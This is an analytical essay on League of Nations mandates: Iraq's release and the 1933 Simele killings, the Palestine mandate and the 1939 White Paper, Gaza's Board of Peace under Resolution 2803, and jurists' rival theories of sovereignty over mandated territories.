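In June 1931 the Commission drew up general conditions for ending a mandate. The Council accepted them in September, and the Commission applied them to Iraq that November. In its special report, printed in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931), the Commission treated readiness as "above all a question of fact." A people needed the institutions of a modern state, and the social conditions and civic spirit to make them work. The Commission agreed with Britain that an ideal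 standard was not required.

| Condition | Did Iraq meet it? |
|---|---|
| A settled government that can run essential services | Yes. Britain said so, and the Commission had no information to the contrary. |
| Ability to maintain its territory and independence | Not with its own forces, but yes if it joined the League and the 1930 treaty took effect. |
| Ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Yes, again on Britain's word. |
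| Enough money for normal government needs | Probably. The Commission would not judge the soundness of a financial system whose currency was not yet in circulation. |
| Laws and courts that give equal justice to all | Yes, with some improvements, and with guarantees at least as strong as those in Iraq's 1931 judicial agreement with Britain. |

The Commission's answer on defense was close to circular, because it counted the British alliance as part of Iraq's ability to stand alone. Iraq had about 10,000 soldiers, against a target of 15,000 set ten years earlier, and the Commission did not think they could stop a foreign invader. It also had to decide whether the alliance was compatible with independence. It found some of the terms "somewhat unusual," but concluded that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence.

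The courts raised a similar problem. The judicial agreement relied on British judges, and Britain planned to add more. In June Rappard had asked why a country able to stand alone would need them. Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner in Iraq, called the question unfair, because foreigners were giving up older legal privileges and needed a transition. British judges could not guarantee a fair result, since they usually sat with two Iraqi colleagues who could outvote them. In a dispute over houses in Baghdad sacred to the Bahá'í faith, the British judge had been in the minority. The Commission considered the outcome a miscarriage of justice, and in November 1931 Britain still had not obtained redress.

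The Commission also wanted Iraq to make several promises to the League. Iraq would sign a declaration protecting racial, linguistic and religious minorities, like those several European states had accepted. It could not change the declaration without the consent of a majority of the Council. Minorities could petition the League, any Council member could raise a violation, and a dispute could go to the Permanent Court. Iraq would also protect freedom of worship and the work of missionaries. The remaining promises covered foreigners' rights in court, debts from the mandate period, existing concessions and other acquired rights, existing international conventions, and favorable trading terms for League members. Most of these protected foreign residents, creditors, companies and governments rather than Iraqis.

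### Britain's word

The Commission admitted that it had never observed Iraq's politics or administration at first hand. It relied on information from a government that wanted to end the mandate, whereas during the revolts in Syria and Samoa it had relied on governments that wanted to stay in control.

Orts had raised the difficulty with Humphrys in June. He said the Commission could see that Iraq had a constitution and ministries, but had to rely on Britain to judge whether it had the public spirit to make them work. He asked whether Britain accepted responsibility for that judgment, and explained that he was thinking above all of the minorities.

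Humphrys replied that in thirty years' experience of Muslim countries he had never found such tolerance as in Iraq. If Iraq proved unworthy of confidence, he said, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government." Orts said he was completely satisfied.

Rappard found the statement impressive but the reasons behind it weaker. Humphrys had pointed out that Muslims, Jews and Christians had lived together in Iraq for centuries, but Rappard thought Arab nationalism might change that. Humphrys had also argued that Assyrian Christians would not keep moving to Iraq if its Muslims were intolerant. Rappard answered that they might be coming for British protection, or because Turkey and Russia were worse.

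Humphrys also opposed a proposal to station a League representative in Iraq to watch over the minorities. He said the Iraqi government would see it as an attack on its sovereignty, minorities would take every grievance to the representative, and the representative would depend on unreliable interpreters. The Commission left the idea out of its recommendations.

Kurds sent petitions, and others wrote on behalf of the Christian minorities. The Commission said it could not tell how far to believe the complaints about the treatment of Christians, but took them as further evidence of fear about the end of the mandate. It warned the Council of the "uncertain fate" facing the Kurds if they lost British protection without equivalent guarantees. It still accepted that Iraq met the conditions, subject to the guarantees. It wrote in its report that it could not have contemplated ending the mandate without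 Humphrys's declaration.

### Simele, August 1933

Iraq signed the declaration in May 1932. The Assembly admitted it to the League on 3 October, which ended the mandate.

Many of Iraq's Assyrians had fled the mountains of southeastern Turkey during the First World War. Britain had recruited thousands of their men into the Levies, a force under British officers that helped put down revolts and guarded air bases. This made the Assyrians unpopular with other Iraqis. Their patriarch, Mar Shimun, wanted them to live together with some autonomy and the government to recognize him as their political leader. The government refused, and in 1933 it detained him in Baghdad.

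In July several hundred armed Assyrians crossed into Syria, hoping to settle there. The French would not let them stay, and when many of them tried to return on 4 August, fighting broke out with Iraqi troops at the border. The army, commanded in the north by Bakr Sidqi, then turned on Assyrians who had taken no part. Assyrians from the area around the village of Simele had gathered there for police protection, and the police had disarmed them. On 11 August soldiers killed about 300 people in the village, nearly all men. Estimates of the dead across the region range from about 600 to 3,000 or more. Soldiers and tribesmen also looted dozens of villages.

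Crowds cheered the returning troops, and the government promoted Bakr Sidqi. When the Council took up the matter in October, Iraq's delegate conceded that there had been excesses. The Council set up a committee to find the Assyrians a home outside Iraq, but did not send an inquiry. The committee considered Brazil and British Guiana. About 9,000 Assyrians eventually settled in Syria. Britain had accepted moral responsibility for Iraq's conduct, but it discouraged an international investigation, which might have weakened a government Britain relied on.

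### Too early, or too useful to Britain?

The killings at Simele seemed to prove Rappard right. They came ten months after admission, and the victims belonged to one of the minorities the Commission had worried about. On this view the League should have waited, or at least insisted on a representative inside the country. The case for a representative seems stronger to me than the case for waiting. Britain still had aircraft in Iraq in August 1933 and did not use them to stop the army, so a longer mandate might not have saved the Assyrians. Britain's recruitment of Assyrians had also contributed to the hostility against them.

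Pedersen puts more weight on what Britain gained from the release. In an interview with Shenk for *Booked*, a series in the magazine Dissent, she describes it as the creation of a client state. In her account, the Commission was reluctant to approve the plan because British-dominated companies controlled Iraq's oil fields and the Royal Air Force controlled its airfields. France and Italy agreed once they had confirmed their shares of the oil. Iraqi leaders cooperated with Britain because they understood that no other kind of independence was on offer. Following the legal scholar Antony Anghie, she calls the result "damaged" sovereignty, which left outsiders with a great deal of economic control. The introduction to the Toynbee Prize Foundation interview adds the motive that Britain preferred influence over a compliant state to constant complaints in Geneva.

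Later events partly support her. In 1941, officers hostile to Britain seized power in Baghdad. Britain used its treaty rights to land troops, defeated the Iraqi army within a month and occupied the country again. By June 1945, according to papers in the Qatar Digital Library file, Iraqi newspapers and members of parliament were demanding a new treaty, but the old one lasted until 1955.

But Iraq ignored British appeals for restraint in August 1933, which a mere client would probably not have done. According to History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State*, foreign armies acted with impunity in Iraq during its first decade of independence, while the Iraqi army became a tool of repression at home. In 1936 Bakr Sidqi led the country's first military coup.

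Both criticisms therefore hold up, because Iraq could attack its Assyrian minority but could not close the British bases. Britain could enforce its treaty right to the bases with its own troops, while the Assyrians relied on a declaration that the League Council had to be willing to enforce.

### Deadlines instead of tests

The Council meant its 1931 conditions to apply to any mandate that came up for release, but it used them only for Iraq. Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan became independent in the 1940s through war and diplomacy. Palestine's Arabs claimed independence under the same clause of the Covenant, without success.

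The class B and C mandates had no test of readiness in practice. A paper that the Commission discussed in June 1931 argued that they were temporary too, since every mandate rested on Article 22. But it argued that the mandatory should normally propose a territory's release from its mandate and in any case had to consent to it. No mandatory ever proposed release for a territory in Africa or the Pacific.

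The UN tried a different approach in Somaliland, which Britain had captured from Italy in 1941. The great powers could not agree on its future, so the General Assembly decided in November 1949 that Italy would govern it under trusteeship and that it would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement. Many Somalis, including the leaders of the Somali Youth League, the main nationalist party, had opposed the return of their former colonial ruler. Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat on an advisory council in Mogadishu, so the UN had the kind of permanent presence that Humphrys had rejected for Iraq.

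Under the League's conditions, a territory's lack of preparation was a reason for the mandatory to stay. Italy had to leave Somaliland whether or not it was ready, so it had ten years to prepare the territory. It held elections for a legislature in 1956 and let Somali ministers take over much of the internal administration. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and joined British Somaliland the same day. The new state was poor, had few trained officials and had not yet agreed on a script for writing Somali.

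Somalia had nine years of elected government before the army seized power in 1969. Iraq, which had passed the League's test, had its first coup four years after independence. Two countries are too few to show which method works better, but they give little reason to think the test predicted stability well.

Later in 1960 the General Assembly rejected the readiness standard altogether. Seventeen new states had joined the UN that year, sixteen of them African. On 14 December the Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, a declaration sponsored by 43 African and Asian countries. It passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Australia and the United States.

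The resolution states that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence." It calls for immediate steps to transfer all powers, without conditions, to the peoples of trust territories and colonies. The Assembly could not amend the Charter's goal of "progressive development" by declaration, and the resolution did not compel anyone to leave. But it shifted the burden of argument to the administering authorities, who could no longer cite a people's lack of preparation as a sufficient reason to stay.

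The Commission's conditions had at least required it to ask about minorities before releasing a territory from its mandate. When Rwanda became independent in July 1962, violence had already driven more than 100,000 Tutsi out of the country. The UN had discussed the danger and called for reconciliation, but it did not require a minorities declaration like Iraq's. After Tutsi exiles attacked in December 1963, officials and armed civilians killed roughly 10,000 Tutsi inside Rwanda.

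## Palestine under the British mandate, and Gaza since 2025

Palestine was a class A mandate like Iraq, so the same paragraph of the Covenant provisionally recognized its independence. Iraq's mandate ended in 1932. In Palestine, Britain had also promised to help the Jewish people, most of whom lived elsewhere, build a national home. Britain governed Palestine until 1948 and never set up an elected legislature there.

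### A trust with two beneficiaries

The League Council approved the Palestine mandate in July 1922. Its preamble repeats the Balfour Declaration, including the proviso that nothing should prejudice the "civil and religious rights" of non-Jewish communities. Article 2 made Britain responsible for securing a Jewish national home, developing self-governing institutions, and protecting the civil and religious rights of all inhabitants. Article 6 required Britain to facilitate Jewish immigration and encourage Jewish settlement on the land, while protecting the "rights and position" of the rest of the population. Arabs made up nearly nine-tenths of Palestine's population, but the mandate never mentions them by name.

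English law expects a trustee with several beneficiaries to treat them fairly, which is possible when the trustee is dividing money. In Palestine, Britain's duties to develop self-government and to establish a Jewish national home conflicted over immigration. An elected assembly would have had an Arab majority, which would almost certainly have voted to stop Jewish immigration and so endangered the national home.

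Supporters of the national home had a serious argument for accepting this. Jews had an ancient connection to Palestine, faced persecution in much of Europe and had no state anywhere, while Arabs expected independence across a far larger area. The Arabs of Palestine answered that nobody had consulted them and that independence in Baghdad or Mecca did nothing for them.

In the summer of 1919 Woodrow Wilson sent an official commission, led by Henry King, a college president, and Charles Crane, a businessman, to ask the people of Syria and Palestine what they wanted. Britain and France declined to take part. King and Crane spent about six weeks in the region and collected 1,863 petitions, of which 72 percent opposed the Zionist program. Among the 260 from Palestine, the figure was 85 percent. The two men acknowledged that Arab nationalist committees had organized many of the petitions, often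 with identical wording, so these figures can't be read as poll results. But they found similar opposition in their interviews, and British officers told them that even starting the Zionist program would take at least 50,000 soldiers.

King and Crane wrote that they had begun with a bias in favor of Zionism. They recommended limiting Jewish immigration, giving up the idea of a Jewish state, and keeping Palestine within a united Syria under an American mandate, or failing that a British one. The peace conference did not act on their report, which was not published until December 1922, after the Council had approved the mandate. Arthur Balfour, the foreign secretary who had signed the declaration, wrote in a memorandum of August 1919 that in Palestine "we do not propose even to go through the form of consulting" the inhabitants' wishes.

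### Petitions to Geneva

Inhabitants could still petition the Mandates Commission, but it would not consider petitions that conflicted with a mandate's terms. This rule excluded the main complaint of Arab leaders, who objected to the Jewish national home that the mandate provided for. Zionists mainly complained that Britain was doing too little to build the national home, and the Commission could take that up as a failure to carry out the mandate.

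The mandate also gave the Zionists an official voice. Article 4 recognized a Jewish agency to advise the administration, and its yearly report went to Geneva with Britain's comments. Britain offered the Arabs a similar agency in 1923, after they had boycotted elections to a proposed legislative council. Arab leaders refused because accepting would have meant accepting the mandate, which left them without an official channel to the Commission.

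In 1930, after Arab attacks on Jews and fighting that killed about 250 people, the Commission declared that Britain's obligations to Arabs and Jews carried equal weight. But during the 1930s, as Jews fled Germany, several members came to see the Jewish national home as the more urgent duty. In 1938 the Commission reported that Britain's limits on Jewish immigration had "partially suspended" the mandate, according to JTA's *Mandates Commission Hits Entry Curbs*, though Britain's representative denied this.

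### The White Paper of 1939

Palestine's Arabs began a revolt in 1936. A British royal commission proposed partition in 1937, which the government first accepted and then dropped. By October 1938 order had broken down so badly that the army took charge of public security. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Thirty-Sixth Session* (1939) record that Alec Kirkbride, a British official, told the Mandates Commission that 99 percent of the rebels in 1938 were villagers from Palestine itself, and that most believed in their cause.

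Britain announced a new policy in a White Paper on 17 May 1939. It would admit 75,000 more Jews over five years, then no more without Arab consent, and it would restrict land sales to Jews. It hoped to create an independent state within ten years, in which Arabs and Jews would share government and Jews would be about a third of the population.

Chaim Weizmann, president of the Jewish Agency, protested on 31 May in a letter sent to the Mandates Commission through the British high commissioner. The Jewish Agency for Palestine's *The Jewish Case Against the Palestine White Paper* (1939) sets out his objections that the policy would put the national home under Arab rule, keep Jews a permanent minority and end the mandate by abandoning its main purpose.

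Malcolm MacDonald, the British colonial secretary, went to Geneva himself that June. The Commission had to decide whether the new policy was compatible with the mandate. Frederik van Asbeck, a Dutch lawyer, argued most fully that it was not. He said that the mandate's paramount purpose was the national home, and that protecting other communities was a subordinate duty. He took "civil and religious rights" to mean the ordinary rights of a minority, which did not include political control. He also pointed out that the Palestine mandate, unlike those for Syria and Iraq, gave the mandatory full powers instead of providing for a national government, and mentioned its termination only as a possibility. Under the White Paper, Jewish immigration after five years would require the consent of the Arabs of Palestine, who were most opposed to it.

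Pierre Orts, now the chairman, asked why the mandate's drafters would have protected the Arabs in this way if they had expected Arabs always to be the majority. Valentine Dannevig said she regretted once voting for self-governing institutions in Palestine, which she thought might take fifty or a hundred years.

MacDonald replied that the mandate came under Article 22, and that independence was inherent in the whole system. He could not believe that the League had meant to guarantee political rights to the inhabitants of every mandate except the Arabs of Palestine. He reminded the members that they had called the two obligations equal in 1930. The army had largely defeated the revolt, he said, but Britain had to take account of the national feeling behind it. Postponing self-government indefinitely would be "tantamount to sitting on the safety valve." When Dannevig objected that the Jews would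 be subject to an Arab majority, he answered that a Jewish majority would raise the same problem for the Arabs, and that neither Britain nor the League would agree to end the mandate until the minority's position was secure.

He was less convincing when he relied on a message that David Hogarth, a British officer, had taken to King Hussein of the Hejaz in January 1918. In it, Britain promised that Jewish settlement would go only as far as was compatible with the "economic and political" freedom of the existing population. Britain had not told the League about the message when the Council approved the mandate. Orts said he had only recently heard of it, and van Asbeck thought it contradicted the Balfour Declaration.

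The Commission concluded that the White Paper did not fit the interpretation it "has always placed on the Palestine mandate," but conceded that other interpretations might be possible, according to *Palestine Mandate*, a New Zealand newspaper article from that August. The members split four to three on whether the policy could conform to the mandate under any other interpretation. Orts, Rappard, van Asbeck and Dannevig thought the terms of the mandate and the intentions of its authors ruled this out. Maurice Hankey of Britain, the French member Giraud and the Count de Penha Garcia of Portugal thought existing circumstances justified the policy, provided the Council did not object.

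Van Asbeck had the stronger argument about the wording of the mandate, while MacDonald had the stronger argument about the Covenant, which the mandate was supposed to carry out. But van Asbeck's position gave most of the inhabitants no route to self-rule until they became a minority or agreed to a Jewish state. MacDonald's position would have closed Palestine to most Jewish refugees when few other countries would take them. He was also defending self-government on behalf of an administration that, by his own account, had made no progress toward it at the national level in twenty years.

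Only the Council could settle the question. According to Hansard (1939), MacDonald expected the Council to have the Commission's report before its September meeting. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and the Council never took up the report. The Commission held its last session that December. Britain enforced its immigration limits throughout the war, while Germany was murdering Europe's Jews.

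### The end of the mandate

Britain referred Palestine to the UN in February 1947. Arab states wanted the International Court of Justice to say whether the UN had any power to partition the country without its inhabitants' consent. A General Assembly committee rejected the request by 21 votes to 20. On 29 November the Assembly recommended an Arab state, a Jewish state and an international regime for Jerusalem under the Trusteeship Council. The Jewish Agency accepted partition, Arab leaders rejected it, and civil war began.

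In March 1948 the United States proposed a temporary UN trusteeship over all of Palestine, but no government would supply the troops to impose it. Israel declared independence on the afternoon of 14 May, the mandate ended that night, and the neighboring Arab states invaded the next day. About 700,000 Palestinians fled or were driven from their homes during the wars of 1947 to 1949, and no Palestinian state emerged. Egypt held Gaza until 1967, when Israel captured it along with the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

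### Did Article 22 already promise independence?

In July 2024 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on Israel's conduct in the territory it captured in 1967. The court found by 11 votes to 4 that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. It treated Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem as one territory. It found that Israel still had obligations in Gaza after withdrawing its soldiers and settlers in 2005, to the extent that Israel kept effective control. The court also held that an occupying power cannot set conditions on Palestinians' right to self-determination.

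The Court mentioned the mandate only as background. Ralph Wilde, a British legal scholar who appeared for the League of Arab States, had argued to the Court that Article 22 gave the people of Palestine a legal right to independence as early as the 1920s, and that Britain violated it by writing the Balfour Declaration into the mandate. The Covenant supports him in one important respect, because League members promised in Article 20 not to make agreements inconsistent with it. On this view, the Council had no power to approve a mandate that overrode Article 22.

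The opposing case also starts from the text of paragraph 4, which refers to "certain communities" without naming Palestine and provides only that their independence can be provisionally recognized. The League Council, which could define a mandatory's powers, chose to give Britain full powers and a duty to the Jewish people. Few lawyers in 1922 thought self-determination was a legal right. *The Board of Peace*, an article in TWAILR, a journal of Third World approaches to international law, replies that the ICJ has retroactively applied the later law of self-determination to the mandates.

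Some supporters of Israel argue that the mandate still has legal effects. Eugene Rostow, an American law professor and former diplomat, argued that the Jewish right to settle in the West Bank survived the mandate because Article 80 of the UN Charter preserved the existing rights of "any peoples." Julia Sebutinde, the ICJ's vice-president, suggested in her dissent from the 2024 opinion that Israel may have inherited the mandate's borders, as many new states inherited colonial ones. An objection to these arguments is that the UN had recommended two states before the mandate ended, and Israel's founders had accepted that plan.

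The ICJ did not need to choose between these readings, because it relied on the law of occupation and the current law of self-determination. The argument about 1922 matters more for what Britain might owe Palestinians and whether partition was lawful.

### UN administration without the Trusteeship Council

After the last trust territories became independent, the UN still governed territory directly. In 1999 the Security Council set up administrations in Kosovo, after NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and in East Timor, after Indonesia's violent withdrawal. In each place a UN official could make laws and appoint judges. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect?*, stresses that both missions were UN bodies answerable to the Secretary-General and the Security Council. The East Timorese had already voted for independence and got it in 2002. The Council left Kosovo's final status open,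 and Kosovo declared independence in 2008 without the Council's agreement. A human rights panel in Kosovo could find the UN mission at fault but could only make recommendations.

### The Board of Peace

Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, attacked Israel in October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. Israel's war in Gaza had killed about 69,000 Palestinians by November 2025, according to the territory's health ministry. A ceasefire took effect in October 2025 under a 20-point plan by Donald Trump, the American president. On 17 November the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803 (2025)* endorsed the plan and authorized the Board of Peace, chaired by Trump, as a "transitional administration" for Gaza.

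The Board sets the framework for rebuilding Gaza, coordinates the money and supervises a committee of "technocratic, apolitical" Palestinians who are to run daily services. It also gives strategic guidance to an International Stabilization Force of foreign troops. The Board is to stay until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed its reform program" and can take back control of Gaza. The Covenant's class A mandates were to last "until such time as" their peoples could stand alone, and the resolution uses the same phrase. It doesn't specify who will decide when the reforms are satisfactory.

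| | Palestine mandate | Gaza under Resolution 2803 |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Britain, with full powers | The Board of Peace, with a Palestinian committee for daily administration |
| Who supervises | The Mandates Commission and the League Council | The Security Council |
| Reports | Every year, followed by questioning in Geneva | Every six months, in writing |
| Inhabitants' say | Petitions, sent through Britain | An unelected committee; no petition procedure |
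| End date | None | 31 December 2027, unless the Security Council extends it |

The end date is an improvement on the mandate, but the supervision is weaker, because the Security Council does not choose the Board's members and has no expert committee to examine its reports. The Board's charter, published in *Full text* (Magid, 2026) in The Times of Israel, does not mention Gaza. It makes Trump chairman by name, with no fixed term. The Board's decisions need his approval, he chooses his own successor, and he has final authority over what the charter means. An executive board could remove him for incapacity by a unanimous vote, but he selects its members and can dismiss them. States join by his invitation for up to three years, or for longer if they contribute more than $1 billion in the first year.

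In *A Veto You Can't See* (JURIST, 2026), Ayesha Naz argues that the Security Council has lent its powers to the Board but cannot review what it does. She wants the General Assembly to ask the ICJ whether this is lawful. Her case grew stronger in June 2026, when US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the administration would convert the Board into a nongovernmental organization.

Other critics object to any such administration, however well supervised. Wilde told Middle East Eye that the resolution is an attempt to codify a trusteeship over Gaza, in breach of Palestinians' right to self-determination. Southey calls the Board a "gatekeeper" that can decide whether Palestinians are ready for sovereignty. In 1960 the General Assembly had rejected readiness as a condition for independence, and sixteen months before the vote the ICJ had rejected conditions set by the occupier. The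 resolution says only that after reform and rebuilding, conditions "may finally be in place" for a path to statehood.

Supporters could answer that Gaza needed a ceasefire, foreign troops and money for rebuilding, and that no rival plan had Israel's agreement. The resolution passed by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records that several states that voted for it shared the critics' objections. Sierra Leone insisted that the Council could not suspend or condition the Palestinian right to statehood. Algeria supported the text as a way to maintain the ceasefire and get Israeli forces out. Panama's representative said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good." The Palestinian Authority also backed the American draft, and Russia gave this as one reason for not vetoing it. The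 Authority's support weakens the claim that the plan had no Palestinian consent, although the Authority has not governed Gaza since 2007 and last held a parliamentary election in 2006.

The plan ties the Israeli army's withdrawal to the disarmament of Hamas. *UN Security Council Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan*, published by the Israeli policy institute JCFA, calls this an essential safeguard and says Palestinians have a chance to rebuild under a government without Hamas. The best practical argument for an American chairman is that Washington has more influence over Israel than any UN official could.

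A year later that influence had achieved little. Egypt, Qatar and Türkiye had announced the fifteen-member Palestinian committee, led by the engineer Ali Shaath, in January 2026, but Israel had not let it into Gaza. Hamas dissolved its own governing committee in July and accepted a roadmap for the next stage. Trump described the agreement as complete disarmament. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas negotiator, said it meant registering and storing weapons, and only as Israel withdrew and reconstruction proceeded, according to Xinhua's *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern Gaza after reported Hamas disarmament pact* (2026).

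The Board delivered its second report to the Security Council in November 2026. Lee and Amiri (2026), in *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza*, quote the report's warning that neither side may treat the other's delay "as license for its own inaction." The Board blamed Israeli strikes and restrictions on supplies as well as Hamas's military activity. Unlike a mandatory, which reported on its own government of a territory, the Board was reporting on a territory it did not yet govern. The resolution does not require Israel, whose decisions kept the committee out, to report to the Council.

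On 29 November Israel approved a first "pilot" deployment of the stabilization force but gave no date. Its foreign minister said the troops would come from Morocco and Uganda, according to AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026). Israel said the troops would aim to disarm Hamas, and that no reconstruction would begin until that happened. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that local health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinian deaths in the violence since the ceasefire, and that about 1.36 million people, 65 percent of the population, were living in tents and makeshift shelters. On 2 December the Palestinian committee was drawing up plans for emergency relief from outside Gaza, according to *Gaza's shadow government draws up plans for emergency relief* (Mohanna, 2026).

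## Who held sovereignty over a mandated territory

Sovereignty is the highest legal authority over a territory, and it normally includes the right to give the territory away. Germany lost sovereignty over its colonies in the peace treaty, but Article 22 of the Covenant did not name a new holder. Lord Milner, the British colonial secretary, wrote in March 1919 that he would leave the question of who held sovereignty to lawyers, and lawyers were still arguing about it in 1950.

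Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, wondered whether the question of who held sovereignty over a mandated territory needed an answer. He pointed out in *Sovereignty of the Mandates* (1923) that the United States had functioned for years under a divided sovereignty that purists considered impossible. The British Empire also managed without settling whether sovereignty had passed to its dominions.

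### What depended on the answer

Mandatories could tax and police their territories without settling who was sovereign, but other powers depended on the answer. A sovereign can cede territory to another state, treat the inhabitants as its nationals and punish them for treason. If the League was sovereign, it could presumably also revoke a mandate. Arnold McNair, a British lawyer who later became a judge of the ICJ, called this last point controversial in *Mandates* (1928). One party can normally end an agreement that the other has seriously broken, but McNair was not sure that this rule applied to a mandate, because a mandate also transferred rights over land and people.

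The uncertainty also hurt trade. Britain could not get Tanganyika's goods the favorable treatment promised in British commercial treaties, because the other countries did not accept that the treaties covered a mandate. Ownership of public property was also in dispute. South Africa wanted full ownership of South West Africa's railways, and France treated public land in Togoland and the Cameroons as its own private domain. William Rappard, then the League's director of mandates, thought ownership would matter only if a territory changed hands, because the old mandatory might then demand compensation for what it left behind.

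A criminal case could depend on who held sovereignty. In January 1937 police in Sydney arrested Galfred Ffrost, a former plantation overseer, on a charge of unlawfully killing a man named Mul Mul in New Guinea. One of the laws for returning him there applied only if New Guinea lay outside the King's dominions. In *Ffrost v. Stevenson* (1937), the High Court of Australia held that New Guinea was outside them, although Australia had complete power over it.

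### Five rival answers

In that case, Chief Justice John Latham noted that Wright's 1930 book, *Mandates Under the League of Nations*, referred to fifty legal discussions of sovereignty. Rappard wrote in a review that the book quoted contradictory opinions and often left readers to draw their own conclusions.

The German jurists Walther Schücking and Hans Wehberg argued in 1921 that the League was sovereign, and the Canadian jurist Percy Corbett agreed in 1924. Mandatories governed "on behalf of the League" and could not change the terms of a mandate without the Council's consent, which suggests that the territory was not theirs. But the League had no power to govern the inhabitants. Latham observed that it did no more in New Guinea than review annual reports.

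Others placed sovereignty with the five "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan), because Germany had renounced its colonies in their favor in the peace treaty. These powers, not the League, had then chosen the mandatories. The Spectator's *The League of Nations* (1929) concluded that all five would have to approve any transfer of a mandate, including the United States, which never joined the League. But the powers took the colonies in order to place them under mandate. States that gained German land outright took on part of Germany's prewar debt, and Germany received credit against its reparations for the public property there, but neither rule applied to mandates. Latham added that the five powers had long since ended their partnership and could not make a law for New Guinea.

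In practice, the mandatory had the best claim to sovereignty, especially in class C mandates. The draft Covenant would have let a mandatory govern class C territories "as if" they were integral portions of its own territory, but Japan's delegate had "if" removed. The jurist Rolin argued in 1920 that mandatories were sovereign. That September, Jan Smuts told the German settlers of South West Africa that its relations with South Africa amounted to "annexation in all but name."

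Daniel van Rees of the Mandates Commission argued in 1923 that full powers of government did not prove ownership, since the British and Dutch East India companies had made laws, run courts and governed millions of people without being sovereign. He called the mandatory "merely the governor of the territory which does not belong to it." Latham offered a clearer test, which was whether the governing state could cede the territory. A state can cede its own possessions, but a mandatory that ceded its mandated territory would defeat the purpose of the mandate.

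Wright preferred the view that sovereignty belonged to the mandatory acting with the Council's consent. This matched practice well. Britain and Belgium had moved the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi with the Council's approval, and South Africa asked the Council before it naturalized German settlers. But Wright's formula works only while the mandatory and the Council agree. If the Council had wanted South Africa to leave South West Africa and South Africa had refused, neither could have acted as sovereign alone.

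The jurist J. Stoyanovsky argued in *La Théorie Générale des Mandats Internationaux* (1925) that sovereignty belonged to the inhabitants, and that the mandatory exercised it for them, as a guardian does for a ward, until they could do so themselves. This theory explains why no state had to cede Iraq to its inhabitants when it became independent in 1932. It also fits the Covenant's description of class A communities as provisionally independent.

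Latham dismissed the idea for New Guinea, writing that placing sovereignty in "the unorganized natives" was "to state a meaningless proposition." But guardianship exists for owners who cannot manage their property, so a lack of government does not settle who owns the territory. His description also did not fit every mandate, since Ruanda-Urundi contained two kingdoms older than German rule. A better objection is that colonial powers had drawn the borders. Britain and France divided Togoland and the Cameroons between them, and Stoyanovsky's theory does not determine whether the owners were the people of each half or of the whole.

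Jurists never agreed on who held sovereignty over a mandated territory, and Smith (2019), in *Sovereignty under the League of Nations Mandates*, argues that politics had to substitute for a legal answer throughout the interwar years. Some lawyers tried to avoid the question. The Institut de Droit International's *Les mandats internationaux* (1931) defined a mandate by its purpose, to give certain populations special guarantees of well-being with the help of a state bound by definite obligations. James Crawford, a later legal scholar cited in Forji Amin's *From Colonizers to Guardians* (2026), held that Article 22 gave each territory a limited legal personality, enough to prohibit annexation.

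### Nationality, 1921 to 1924

The League had to decide more quickly whether the inhabitants had become nationals of the mandatory. Rappard warned the Mandates Commission in October 1921 that letting a mandatory impose its nationality would help those who saw class C mandates as "disguised annexation." Wright's *Status of the Inhabitants of Mandated Territory* (1924) describes the inquiry that followed. Japan's representative thought the inhabitants needed a new legal status. Belgian ministers first wanted to protect the people of Ruanda-Urundi by making them Belgian nationals. They changed their position after Rappard pointed out that this might restrict the inhabitants' right to petition the League and the League's right to supervise their treatment.

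On 23 April 1923 the Council ruled that native inhabitants of class B and C mandates had a status distinct from that of the mandatory's nationals. The mandatory could not remove this distinction by any general measure. Inhabitants did not gain the mandatory's nationality by receiving its protection, but individuals could choose naturalization if the mandatory's law allowed it. The Council also wanted each mandatory to give the inhabitants a title that described their status.

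South Africa obtained an exception for the Germans of South West Africa. Walton, its high commissioner, said South Africa could not govern the territory unless the Germans became citizens. Once naturalized, they could take part in its government on equal terms with the South Africans living there. The Council had no objection, provided each person could decline citizenship, and only Hjalmar Branting of Sweden abstained. A South African law of 1924 then naturalized the Germans collectively.

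The settlers of the defeated power therefore gained citizenship and a share in government, while the Africans for whose benefit the mandate existed gained neither. The Council meant the separate status to keep Africans under the League's protection. South African nationality would also have given them few political rights, since most Africans in South Africa could not vote.

### Treason without ownership: *Rex v. Christian*

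Seven months after the nationality ruling, South Africa's highest court decided that a man could owe allegiance to the mandatory power without being its national. The case was an appeal by Jacobus Christian, a leader of the Bondelswarts in the revolt of 1922, against his conviction for high treason.

South African law took this crime from Roman-Dutch law, which the Dutch had brought to the Cape. The crime required an attack on a power with *majestas*, or supreme authority. The defense argued that only a sovereign power that acknowledged no superior had *majestas*, and that a mandatory was not such a power.

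The judges accepted much of this argument. In Wright's account, they found that Germany had not ceded South West Africa to anyone, because neither side had intended a cession. The League could not be sovereign either, since it was an association of states, with no territory or subjects of its own. The government of South West Africa was not sovereign or independent, and the League Council had some authority to supervise it.

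The judges then separated *majestas* into an external and an internal part. Externally, the mandate restricted South Africa's power over the territory, but internally South Africa had full power to make and administer law, subject only to limits it had accepted by agreement. The court held that internal *majestas* was enough for a charge of treason. South Africa was in any case an independent state that had signed the peace treaty, so it could possess *majestas* when acting as a mandatory. The judges dismissed the appeal on 30 November 1923.

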